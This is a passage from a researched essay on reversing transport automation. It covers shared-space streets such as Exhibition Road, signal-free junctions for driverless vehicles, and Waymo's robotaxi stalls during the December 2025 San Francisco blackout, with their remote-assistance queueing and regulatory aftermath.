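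The 2008 filming took place in the student holidays, and the 2011 filming took place as the work was finishing, before people had time to get used to the street. At Thurloe Street, encounters between pedestrians and vehicles fell from 255 to 8 while the number of people crossing doubled. This is a very good result for pedestrians, but it came from removing most of the cars, which a council could also do on a street with kerbs.

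Kaparias and Wang (2020), in *Vehicle and Pedestrian Level of Service in Street Designs*, found that the speed of vehicles with a clear road ahead fell from 45.5 to 31.2 km/h on the new street. The street also had a narrower carriageway and a 20 mph (32 km/h) limit, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the missing kerbs.

Kaparias and Wang also graded the street from A to F by a standard American method. The two pavements on the main stretch rose from D to B. Motor traffic on the same stretch rose from D to C at midday, even though its average speed fell from 20.8 to 15.8 km/h. The method compares average speed with the speed on a clear road, which had fallen further. At the junction with Cromwell Road, the average delay in the evening rush hour fell from 11.5 to 6.8 seconds per vehicle. But this junction had kept its traffic lights, and the council had banned most turns there. Southbound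 traffic arriving from Exhibition Road in the evening had fallen from 744 vehicles an hour to 144. Kaparias and Wang acknowledge that the drop in traffic was decisive and that the vehicles had gone elsewhere, possibly making other streets worse.

Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Analysing the perceptions and behaviour of cyclists in street environments*, counted an average of 33 cyclists an hour on the main stretch before the work, and 91 and 50 an hour at two cameras afterwards. The first count was in August and the second in December, when the nearby universities were open, so the rise may partly reflect the time of year. Many cyclists said they were confused about where they were supposed to ride.

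### People who cannot negotiate by sight

A street can be legible to most people but not to blind pedestrians, who cannot make eye contact with drivers. Kerbs had shown them and their guide dogs where the road began, tactile paving had guided them with ridges or bumps they could feel underfoot, and signal-controlled crossings had stopped the traffic for them. In its *Response to decision to reverse shared space scheme on Exhibition Road*, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) complains that shared-space schemes often removed all three.

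Others lost out as well. *Shared Space*, a paper hosted by the Australasian College of Road Safety, lists deaf people, who may not hear a vehicle or bicycle behind them, and older people or those with limited mobility, who may be too slow to get out of the way. Children and people with cognitive impairments may struggle without clear cues about when to cross. Courtesy crossings helped less than they seemed to because they had no legal basis and depended on drivers' goodwill, as The Times (2016) reported.

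Some of these people stop coming. Lord Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords, found in a 2015 survey that 35% of respondents actively avoided shared space. In Ashford, one parent who spoke to Moody and Melia no longer let their child cross the square alone. Accident counts and cameras don't record people who stay away, so if a blind person had given up on Exhibition Road, its figures would have improved because there would have been one fewer encounter with a car.

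In MVA's interviews, which had very small samples, people with impaired vision preferred raised kerbs, while those with other disabilities preferred a flat surface. A council that restores a continuous kerb may help blind people but obstruct wheelchair users, so it would also need ramps where people cross.

The objections eventually changed national policy. In July 2018 the Department for Transport, which had published its shared-space guidance seven years earlier, told local authorities to halt new schemes. The transport minister Nusrat Ghani said the schemes "just don't work" for blind and partially sighted people. In a statement probably from 2019, RNIB called the halt a partial pause because it did not cover streets already built or schemes that councils had already approved. RNIB was still asking the government and councils to end shared-space schemes for good.

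### Undoing a street

The approach to Exhibition Road changed twice, and the first change was much cheaper. Kensington and Chelsea Council originally planned a fully shared surface, but dropped the plan in July 2009 after a critical road safety audit and pressure from disability campaigners (Forster, 2009, *Shared surface plan for Exhibition Road axed in favour of ‘safe space’*). The new plan kept the single level but separated the zones with strips of ribbed tactile paving 80 centimetres wide. An alliance of 28 disability groups said that this did not go far enough. The council commissioned tests of the strips in a street in December 2010 and February 2011. The project was completed on 8 December 2011, according to the council's *The Exhibition Road Project*.

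In 2009 the council had to pay for new drawings and some research, but after 2011 any change meant digging up granite. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, except that the harm was foreseeable, since the disability groups had described it two years before the street was finished.

After the street opened, the council made small corrections, such as building a raised island to stop drivers making illegal turns at Cromwell Road. It later decided to reverse the scheme. RNIB welcomed the decision and asked for the return of kerbs and controlled crossings, but its statement gives no construction date or price. The council's page, last updated in April 2020, mentions the island but no restored kerbs. Exhibition Road therefore shows that a council can change its mind about an expensive street, but it is poor evidence of what a physical reversal costs.

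The relevant switching cost is the price of the new work and the disruption while it goes on, not the £29 million already spent, which the council cannot get back by leaving the street alone. The work would probably involve changing the drainage as well as adding kerbs, since the drains run in channels along a street designed to be level. But a reversal need not bring back everything from 2008. A street could get its kerbs and signals back and keep the extra room for pedestrians, and RNIB did not ask for the guardrails or the wide carriageway.

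Smaller reversals have been easier. In 1998, Drachten removed the traffic lights from De Drift, a junction a few minutes from the Laweiplein that carried about 15,000 motor vehicles and 7,000 bicycle trips a day. Drivers there had to give way to traffic from the right. Gerlach and colleagues report that residents later asked for pedestrian crossings over the main road and got them, with the usual signs and contrasting guide strips. Bocholt had to add metal studs to show drivers where the carriageway ran across its market square. The regional government had asked for a gutter in a different colour as a condition of its grant, but the town had left it out to keep the square looking uniform. Both towns could make these additions without rebuilding the surface. Kerbs are harder to restore because they change the level of the street.

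Haren, a suburb of Groningen, kept the scheme it built on its main shopping street in 2003, when about 8,000 vehicles a day used the street. The design was cautious. Away from the junctions, the pavements were level with the road, but different paving, trees and lamps marked them off, and railings kept parked cars out. When Project for Public Spaces toured the street, Willem Foorthuis of the Shared Space Institute said that motorists had not objected, because those going further could turn off onto a parallel fast road. This followed Monderman's advice about the fast network, and few people had a reason to want the old street back.

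### How far the comparison goes

Shared space and machine coordination both remove signals, but Monderman removed them so that people would use more judgement, whereas a junction designed only for driverless vehicles gives people no chance to use any. Drachten is therefore no evidence that people could manage at such a junction after its computer failed. Drivers at the Laweiplein practise negotiating every day, at low speed, in a place designed for them to see one another. Passengers in driverless vehicles would be negotiating for the first time, perhaps without a steering wheel.

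Shared space is also less fragile than the traffic lights it replaces. It keeps working during a power cut, such as the one that left signals dark in San Francisco in December 2025. For people who can see and move quickly, it always does most of what a working fallback needs to do, because it doesn't depend on an automatic system.

Going back is easier for the same reason. People who walked down Exhibition Road probably used kerbs and signalled crossings elsewhere the same day. The Times put the number of adapted roads in Britain at about 100, a tiny share of the network. Nobody forgot how traffic lights work, firms went on making them, and engineers still had standards for installing them. If a whole country handed its junctions to machines for twenty years, the knowledge, the manufacturers and the standards could all disappear. Shared-space streets therefore probably make reversal look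 easier than it would be after machine coordination had spread.

They are a better guide to the physical work. Removing a kerb and putting it back both require construction, even when the law is clear and everyone still has the skills. A city that wants to be able to reverse the change could keep an ordinary road alongside the new one, as Haren did. It could also reverse the order used at De Drift and keep the crossings until it knows whether people can do without them.

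Junctions for driverless vehicles can also exclude people who cannot follow the new rule, as shared space does with people who cannot see. Only a vehicle that can send a reservation request can use such a junction, so anyone on foot, on a bicycle or in an old car is excluded unless designers make separate provision for them. The people who can take part may find the new arrangement faster and see no reason to pay for changing it. In Britain, disability groups campaigned for years before they won a pause on new shared-space schemes, and the pause left existing streets as they were.

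## Road junctions designed for driverless vehicles only

The Dutch town of Drachten removed the traffic lights from its main junction so that people would watch one another. A junction for driverless vehicles can do without lights because a computer schedules each crossing before the vehicle arrives. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) compares this to booking a hotel room. The guest gives an arrival time, a length of stay and the space needed, and the hotel accepts or refuses without explaining its policy.

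### How a vehicle books its way across

A crossing takes four steps.

1. The vehicle sends its request, which includes how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The intersection manager simulates the crossing. It treats the junction as a grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the main experiments, and moves a virtual copy of the vehicle across it in small steps of time, noting which tiles the vehicle would cover at each moment. It adds a margin of space and time in case the vehicle is slightly off course, early or late.
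3. The manager grants or refuses the request. It tries the crossing up to twice, once with the vehicle accelerating through the junction and once at a steady speed. If another vehicle holds any of the tiles at the wrong moment in both versions, the manager refuses. The vehicle then slows down and can ask again within half a second.
4. The vehicle crosses exactly as agreed. It may not enter at all without a reservation, and it has to cancel if it can't keep to the one it has.

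The manager handles requests in the order they arrive, so in early simulations vehicles further back sometimes booked the space that the one at the front needed, and the whole lane stayed stuck behind it. Dresner and Stone solved this by having the manager estimate each vehicle's distance as v × (t_a − t), its arrival speed multiplied by the time left until it arrives. After refusing one vehicle, the manager also refuses any in the same lane that seem to be further away, until the one in front has its slot.

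A lost message causes a delay but no collision, because a vehicle that receives no message stays out of the junction. For the same reason, a power failure at the junction manager should bring traffic to a safe stop and keep it stopped.

A breakdown inside the junction is more dangerous. Vehicles pass so close to one another that each has to ignore its own sensors while crossing, or it would brake for collisions that would not happen. *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) simulates a vehicle stopping dead in a busy junction with six lanes in each direction. Without safety measures, more than 70 vehicles crashed before the rate of collisions slowed. When the junction manager stopped granting reservations, the average fell to about three crashed vehicles, and when it also warned every vehicle, the average fell to fewer than two. Dresner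 and Stone argue that the junction would still be safer overall than today's, because driver error causes over 95% of accidents and driverless vehicles would nearly eliminate that error.

Passengers could do little to help, and one who saw a near miss coming and braked might cause a collision. For this kind of fast failure, Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response. Dresner and Stone decided against ordering every vehicle to stop, because stopped vehicles become obstacles for the rest. They left the question of how to restart the junction efficiently after a crash to future work.

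### A delay of 99 seconds or 2.5

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 90 km/h, the average delay reached only 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere later analysed a similar design mathematically. Tachet, Santi and colleagues, in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, give each vehicle a time slot, much as air traffic controllers do with landing aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *The Scary Efficiency of Autonomous Intersections* reports these delays for a crossing of two single-lane roads:

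| A vehicle arrives every | Average delay at a traffic light | Average delay with slots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | about 5 seconds | under 1 second |
| 2.5 seconds | about 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 99 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The saving in the last row is so large because the traffic light is operating close to capacity. In simple models of queues, the average wait grows roughly in proportion to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 98% of capacity, that expression equals 49. Doubling the capacity with the same traffic reduces ρ to 49% and the expression to about 1. In quieter traffic, the saving is only a few seconds.

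Whether slots double a junction's capacity depends on the order in which vehicles cross. A vehicle can closely follow another from the same road, but one from the crossing road has to leave a gap about 1.5 seconds longer. If vehicles cross strictly in order of arrival, the junction loses that time whenever the next vehicle comes from the other road, and Tachet and colleagues found that it then has barely more capacity than a traffic light. Their better method, which doubles capacity, briefly holds some vehicles back so that several from the same road can cross together. Traffic lights also group vehicles, but lose five to eight seconds at every change. In heavy traffic, the method therefore works rather like a traffic light that can change very quickly. According to MIT News, vehicles keep moving at a steady, moderate speed rather than travelling faster.

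The comparison also favours slots because it leaves out pedestrians and uses a traffic light with fixed timings, whereas many real lights detect queues and adjust. Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani (2025), in *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections*, compared a signal-free junction with one that had an adjusting light. The signal-free junction carried at most 6,840 vehicles an hour and the other 6,680, a difference of about 2%, although delays were much lower without the signal when there was little traffic. Their design has no central manager, and a design with one might do better. Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Based Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*, got a large gain over an adjusting light by optimising all the crossings together. They acknowledge that their small junction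 made the light look worse, because vehicles waiting to turn left blocked those behind. A doubling is therefore closer to the best case than to what a city should expect.

### When some of the drivers are human

IEEE Spectrum warned that a single human driver trying to get through would probably cause an enormous number of accidents. Dresner and Stone's solution was to keep traffic lights for human drivers, who obey them as usual. When a lane has a green light, the manager reserves every tile that a vehicle from that lane might use, even if no vehicle is there. Driverless vehicles may also cross on red if they can book tiles that are still free.

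This is safe but wastes a lot of space. When half the drivers were human, the human drivers waited no longer than at an ordinary light, and the driverless vehicles waited slightly less. Average delay fell sharply when fewer than 10% of drivers were human, because the lights could then turn green for one lane at a time and leave the rest of the junction to driverless vehicles. But in the runs with 5% human drivers, those drivers waited much longer than average and, in light traffic, longer than at an ordinary light. If the city left all the lights red, human drivers would be stuck "indefinitely".

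Dresner and Stone present this sequence as an advantage because they wanted nobody ever to have a net reason to stop the system's expansion. The sequence is a problem for anyone who may want to reverse that expansion. The early stages do not make human drivers worse off, so they have no reason to object. By the time their service gets worse, they are one driver in twenty, and the easiest remedy for each of them is to buy a driverless car.

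*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the last human drivers matter so much. In its simulations, performance improved until about 60% of vehicles were automated, then levelled off. With full automation, throughput was only 0.4% above the baseline, apparently because the junction was near capacity whatever the mix. If real junctions behave like this, a city could get most of the benefit while people still drove, and would have little reason to exclude them. But the study uses a different control method from Dresner and Stone's, which may explain the different results better than anything general about human drivers.

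### Pedestrians need a gap

At an ordinary junction, a red light stops the cars on one road, and pedestrians can cross it while traffic on the other road moves. A slot junction never has to stop a whole road at once, so, as Niels and colleagues point out, pedestrians will get no gap unless the system reserves one. Asian Scientist's *Slot Intersections Could Mean The Death Of Traffic Lights* reported that slot junctions "can easily accommodate" pedestrians and bicycles, but later simulations show that doing so can take up a good deal of capacity.

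Niels and colleagues simulated 200 people an hour crossing one of the junction's four arms. Sensors detected them and requested a green phase, which a central program scheduled along with the vehicles. With a green phase of 5.4 seconds, plus time for slow walkers to finish, vehicles still had shorter delays than at an adjusting traffic light, and pedestrians waited about as long. With 10.8 seconds of green, the junction could not carry 2,800 vehicles an hour. The same method had handled 4,000 an hour without pedestrians, so the longer phase cut capacity by more than 30%, even with people crossing only one arm. It did not shorten pedestrians' average wait either, because the program scheduled green phases less often. The adjusting light could not carry 2,800 vehicles an hour either, so the new design still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the simulations without pedestrians.

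Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Research on Two-Stage Pedestrian Crossing Inductive Signal Control Strategy for Autonomous Intersection* that most studies of these junctions ignore pedestrians. In their design, people cross in two stages, with an island in the middle and barriers that open only on green. They also review other proposals, including moving the crossing away from the junction and carrying pedestrians across in automated shuttles. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) addresses pedestrians who step out without warning. In its theoretical framework, which requires no action from the pedestrian, the vehicle that detects the person switches to an emergency mode while the system replans the paths of all the others.

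Several of these "signal-free" junctions bring back signals for pedestrians. That makes it easier to return the junctions to human drivers because the poles and power supply remain, but drivers can't use a pedestrian light to know when to go.

### Designs that leave people a way in

Dresner and Stone's version with lights would be the easiest to undo. Their program can run the junction as an ordinary traffic light, so a planned return to human driving would require little more than a change of settings, provided people still had cars they could drive. If the program failed, the city would also need a simple, separate controller for the lights.

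Engineers at North Carolina State University propose adding a fourth, white light to traffic signals (*Researchers Propose a Fourth Light on Traffic Signals*). During the "white phase", driverless vehicles help to control the junction. When enough of them approach, they coordinate with one another and with the junction's computer and turn on the white light, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2023). Human drivers then follow the vehicle in front. Simulations showed shorter journeys through the junction and lower fuel use, and the university later reported shorter waits for pedestrians. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why traffic signals may need to change to accommodate self-driving cars* (2023), cities could adopt parts of the idea with only minor changes to junctions and existing automated vehicles.

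The white phase has a good fallback if coordination fails, because the junction still has red, yellow and green lights, and drivers who know what they mean. Drivers who spent years following the car in front might get worse at judging a junction for themselves, but they would at least still be driving.

Soltani and colleagues propose a junction with no manager or radio messages. Each vehicle uses its own sensors to work out which vehicle will reach each point of conflict first, and gives way if another has priority. With realistic sensor errors, average delay at 4,800 vehicles an hour rose from 4.1 to 8.1 seconds, but no vehicles collided. A junction like this could keep working through a power cut or a network failure, but a mistake in the shared rules would affect every vehicle. The design also does little for human control. Soltani and colleagues suggest that driverless vehicles could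 give way to human drivers who had already claimed the space ahead, but they call the idea "purely conceptual" and have not simulated it.

### What exists in 2026

The full design remains a proposal. *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure* (2026) tests it in simulation, for a future in which autonomous vehicles are widespread. Robotaxis already carry passengers, but on existing streets with ordinary traffic lights.

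The physical tests have been very small in scale. Fortune (2024) reported that the North Carolina team used model cars small enough to hold. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), five small automated vehicles crossed a model junction at no more than half a metre per second. In a second test, a person drove one of the five, and the system went back to managing the remaining vehicles once that vehicle had crossed. According to the paper, researchers had evaluated such systems mainly in simulations. Soltani and colleagues plan to try their method on small robots next.

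So nobody has yet had to dismantle one of these junctions, and what a return would involve has to come from the designs themselves.

### What a city would have to put back

A city that had built the purest version, with no lights and no human drivers, would need most of the following before people could use the junction again:

- **Signals.** It would need lights, poles, cables, a controller and a timing plan for current traffic. Dresner and Stone could count on existing lights and an established industry to make them, but neither might survive decades without demand.
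- **Lanes and markings.** *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure* proposes removing lanes as well as lights, because driverless vehicles can travel closer together side by side. If the city had given the spare width to trees or buildings, human drivers might not have enough room.
- **Space to queue.** Vehicles approaching a slot junction spread out along the road, while those at a light wait in line and need turning lanes.
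- **Clear views.** Drivers have to see one another at the corners, whereas vehicles that book by radio do not, so planners may have let something block the view.
- **Crossings.** People on foot would need signals, buttons and places to wait, unless the city had kept them.
- **Cars and drivers.** The vehicles would need steering wheels and pedals, and enough people would need to know how to drive. A city can't supply either by rebuilding a junction.

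A stop sign on each approach would be much cheaper than signals and might be enough for a quiet junction. A busy junction would also have to handle the extra traffic that the slots had made possible. In the MIT comparison, when a vehicle arrives every two seconds, the average delay is 2.5 seconds with slots and would rise to 99 seconds as soon as traffic lights returned. Cutting traffic by a fifth, to one vehicle every 2.5 seconds, would reduce the delay with lights to about 10 seconds. If traffic had grown to twice the lights' capacity, the city would have to remove about half of it before the lights could handle the rest.

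## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. The city still had ordinary traffic lights, and many of them went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, but many of the cars stopped in the road and waited for a person to confirm that they could go.

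Waymo's driving system is AI in everyday commercial use, so the blackout is more direct evidence about AI than the examples of container terminals or typewriters. But the weak point was mostly the number of staff available to answer the cars' requests.

### From noon to six o'clock

Waymo (2026) described the day in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid robotaxi rides in the state.

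- Noon: some signals were already dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble crossing them.
- About 3 pm: Waymo began returning some cars to their depot, because its own facilities had lost power.
- About 5 pm: requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed where they were, at dark junctions, until an answer came.
- About 5:55 pm: Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

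Videos of cars stranded in the middle of junctions were spreading by dusk, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Mayor Daniel Lurie said two days later that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that the company complied (quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Withdrawing the cars took time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

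### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone retrieved the car, sometimes after it had already parked out of the way. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that nobody can be certain the cars needed help each time.

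SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. It appears to have confused stops with vehicles, since only 829 robotaxis were there and they stopped nearly twice each on average. Local News Matters also gave the figure as a number of vehicles.

The authority's count of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's account, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. By the authority's account, Waymo cars also cost an ambulance 40 minutes and got in the way of fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. Three or more cars caused these delays, and first responders moved at least two of them themselves. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in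 at least one case.

Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed successfully that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, roughly three-quarters of the crossings would have gone without one. That is a respectable rate per crossing, but it is a less useful measure of the effect on traffic, because one stopped car can hold up everyone behind it, including an ambulance.

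### Why the rule was not enough

The industry uses the term "remote assistance" for staff who advise a driverless car from a distance when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's agents provide information or suggest a path, and the software can reject either. They do not steer the car. Waymo told Congress in a letter that agents normally answer within seconds and that the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car.

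About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The company has not published the number for the day of the blackout. It plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from expected mileage.

This kind of planning works well as long as cars run into trouble at different times. Roadworks that cause problems for a car in Phoenix don't affect one in Los Angeles. In the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same problem within a few hours. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

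An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can back up. Suppose 20 agents serve 800 cars on the road, and each request takes an agent half a minute. The agents can then answer 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car drives for 40 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 20 requests a minute and the agents are busy half the time.

Now the lights fail, and each car sends a request after every 16 minutes of driving. That makes 50 requests a minute, and at first the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. The growth slows because a car that is already waiting cannot send another request. Eventually the 800 cars are sharing 40 answers a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for 16 of those minutes and stands still for the other 4. In general, once the agents cannot keep up,

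average wait = N·s/c − T

where N is the number of cars, s the minutes an agent spends on each request, c the number of agents, and T the minutes a car drives between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | about 30 seconds | about 10 |
| 16 minutes | 50 | 4 minutes | 160 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 10 minutes | 400 |
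| 5 minutes | 160 | 15 minutes | 600 |

The average wait cannot exceed 20 minutes here, because at worst all 800 cars are in the queue. With twice as many cars and the same staff, the limit would be 40 minutes.

The example may also explain why the afternoon was quiet. In it, requests can nearly double, from 20 a minute to just under 40, with little effect on waiting, but another ten a minute leaves 160 cars standing in the street. Waymo's filing gives no cause for the surge at about 5 pm, but the cause need not have been dramatic.

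Real cars would do better than this because they sometimes resolve their own questions while they wait, but they would also do worse because they block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Agents may need to free one particular car before any of those behind it can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

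### A novel event or a foreseeable one

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", and conditions were bad. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home, and BART trains and Muni's light rail cut back service. Human drivers were stuck in the congestion too. Waymo concluded that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in the new rules it was considering.

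Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. Koopman thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

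By Waymo's timeline, the delay that Koopman objects to lasted from about 5 pm to 5:55 pm. That is not outrageous for a company working out what has gone wrong, but the five hours before it are harder to defend. Signals had been dark since noon, and the company knew that its cars sometimes sent requests at dark signals and how many agents it had to answer them. It could have brought in more staff or taken some cars off the road while everything was still working. Smith describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated vehicles.

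City officials were angriest about the burden on emergency crews. Futurism reported that Supervisor Alan Wong objected at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's crews were doing too much of this work. One of them accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps" on the evening of the blackout, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

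Outsiders still cannot check whether the staffing was reasonable. On 9 January, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

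Koopman's argument is stronger, and Waymo's own remedies support it. One of the first was an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner.

### Letting the cars go without asking

The other remedy is to have the cars ask for help less often. Waymo can now tell its fleet which regions have a blackout. A car that meets a dark signal in one of those regions has more reason to believe the light is out, and can treat the junction as a four-way stop without contacting an agent. In the queue example, halving the requests would clear the 160 waiting cars as well as doubling the agents would, and would cost less.

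Whether this strengthens the fallback or only removes a human check depends on how often agents overruled the car. If they nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the check added delay and little safety. If they often kept a car from driving into a junction at the wrong moment, dropping the check makes crossings more dangerous. Nobody outside the company can tell, because all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

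The check could fail. The same report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

The change is probably an improvement for blackouts, because it brings the cars closer to human drivers, who handle a dark signal without staff or a connection. Smith pointed out that the cars could not have received any help if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications. A car that already had the blackout information could keep driving during such a failure, but one that had not yet received it would be no better off than before.

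But agents used to look at individual junctions, and now a few people make one decision for a whole region, so a mistake can affect every car there. The four-way-stop rule is also wrong at a dark junction where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were that Saturday. The car has to notice the officer by itself. There is some reason to doubt that it always will, because in November 2026 a Waymo on a freeway tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

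The change also does not help anyone outside the car take control of it. A firefighter blocked by a stalled robotaxi still needs a working manual override or a person who answers the phone.

### July crowds, November floods

Waymo applied in January 2026 to carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency protested, citing the blackout as an example of how stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the cars' safety on the road. They did ask Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, and approved the expansion on 14 August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The transit agency also wanted local governments to have a say in whether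 such services come to their communities. Waymo replied that the commission had already considered and rejected a local veto, which would have produced a patchwork of rules.

Six weeks before the approval, more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and Waymo cars were prominent in the gridlock. Some stalled or ran out of battery and needed towing, according to Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. The city's transport agency also apologised for its own failures that night. Marking a blackout region would have helped little, since the crowds seem to have caused most of the trouble.

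Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for statewide standards. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wanted a working override system, more openness around major events, and proof that the vehicles could cope with large incidents. His letter cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" on 4 July. If those reports are right, the cars lacked working physical controls, one of the five things a fallback needs. Later that month, with the mayor's support, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

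On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 on 5 November, and the incident with the police vehicles followed a day later on Highway 280. Similar incursions into construction zones had occurred in May. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and does not affect ordinary streets, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo noted that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also restricted its freeway driving in other states. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that this was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides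 in California.

A week after the order, several robotaxis caused jams on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When storms and exceptionally high tides were later forecast, Waymo stopped rides across the Bay Area in advance, from 4 am on 23 November (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). This was clearly better management than during the December blackout, when the suspension came almost six hours after the first signals failed.

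### Who drives when the robotaxis stop

These halts are good evidence that people still control the service. The DMV removed the cars from a class of road by changing a permit, and Waymo withdrew its Bay Area fleet twice in a week. The city has less control. In December Lurie had to ask the company to clear the streets, and in July he had to ask the state for better rules.

The halts were bearable because human drivers could still carry passengers. On the night of the blackout, Tyler Cervini called an Uber to get to the airport because his local train station had closed. The driver had to swerve between five Waymos crowding the junction outside Cervini's apartment, but got him there. San Francisco had not rebuilt its streets around driverless cars, so its traffic lights worked for everyone as before once the power returned. If most drivers had found other work, a city would still have the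 legal power to halt its robotaxis, but using it would be much harder in practice.

Bad weather further complicates this. Before the November storms, officials asked people to avoid nonessential travel, which reduced demand for rides, but essential trips remained. Speaking about the July gridlock, Smith told ABC7 that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. He accepted keeping robotaxis away from major events as a short-term measure in some situations, but not as a permanent solution.

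Human drivers therefore serve as the backup when robotaxis stop in an emergency, though nobody pays them to be on standby. They are available during a storm because they make a living driving on ordinary days, and robotaxis are competing with them for that work. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, wants California to limit self-driving cars to 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles. He is concerned about jobs, but a limit would also keep human drivers available for emergencies.

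Waymo told Congress that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that advantage holds as the fleet grows, a strict limit on driverless cars would mean more injuries every year in exchange for protection in a few emergencies. It would also restrict a service supported by several organisations of blind people, whose members cannot drive themselves. A higher limit, or a payment to keep enough human drivers on call, might protect the reserve of human drivers with less harm, but choosing either would require an estimate of how many drivers a city needs in an emergency. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee on transport, since disbanded, recommended analysing how a loss of skill or labour would affect evacuations.

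## Railway signals removed and radio beacons kept

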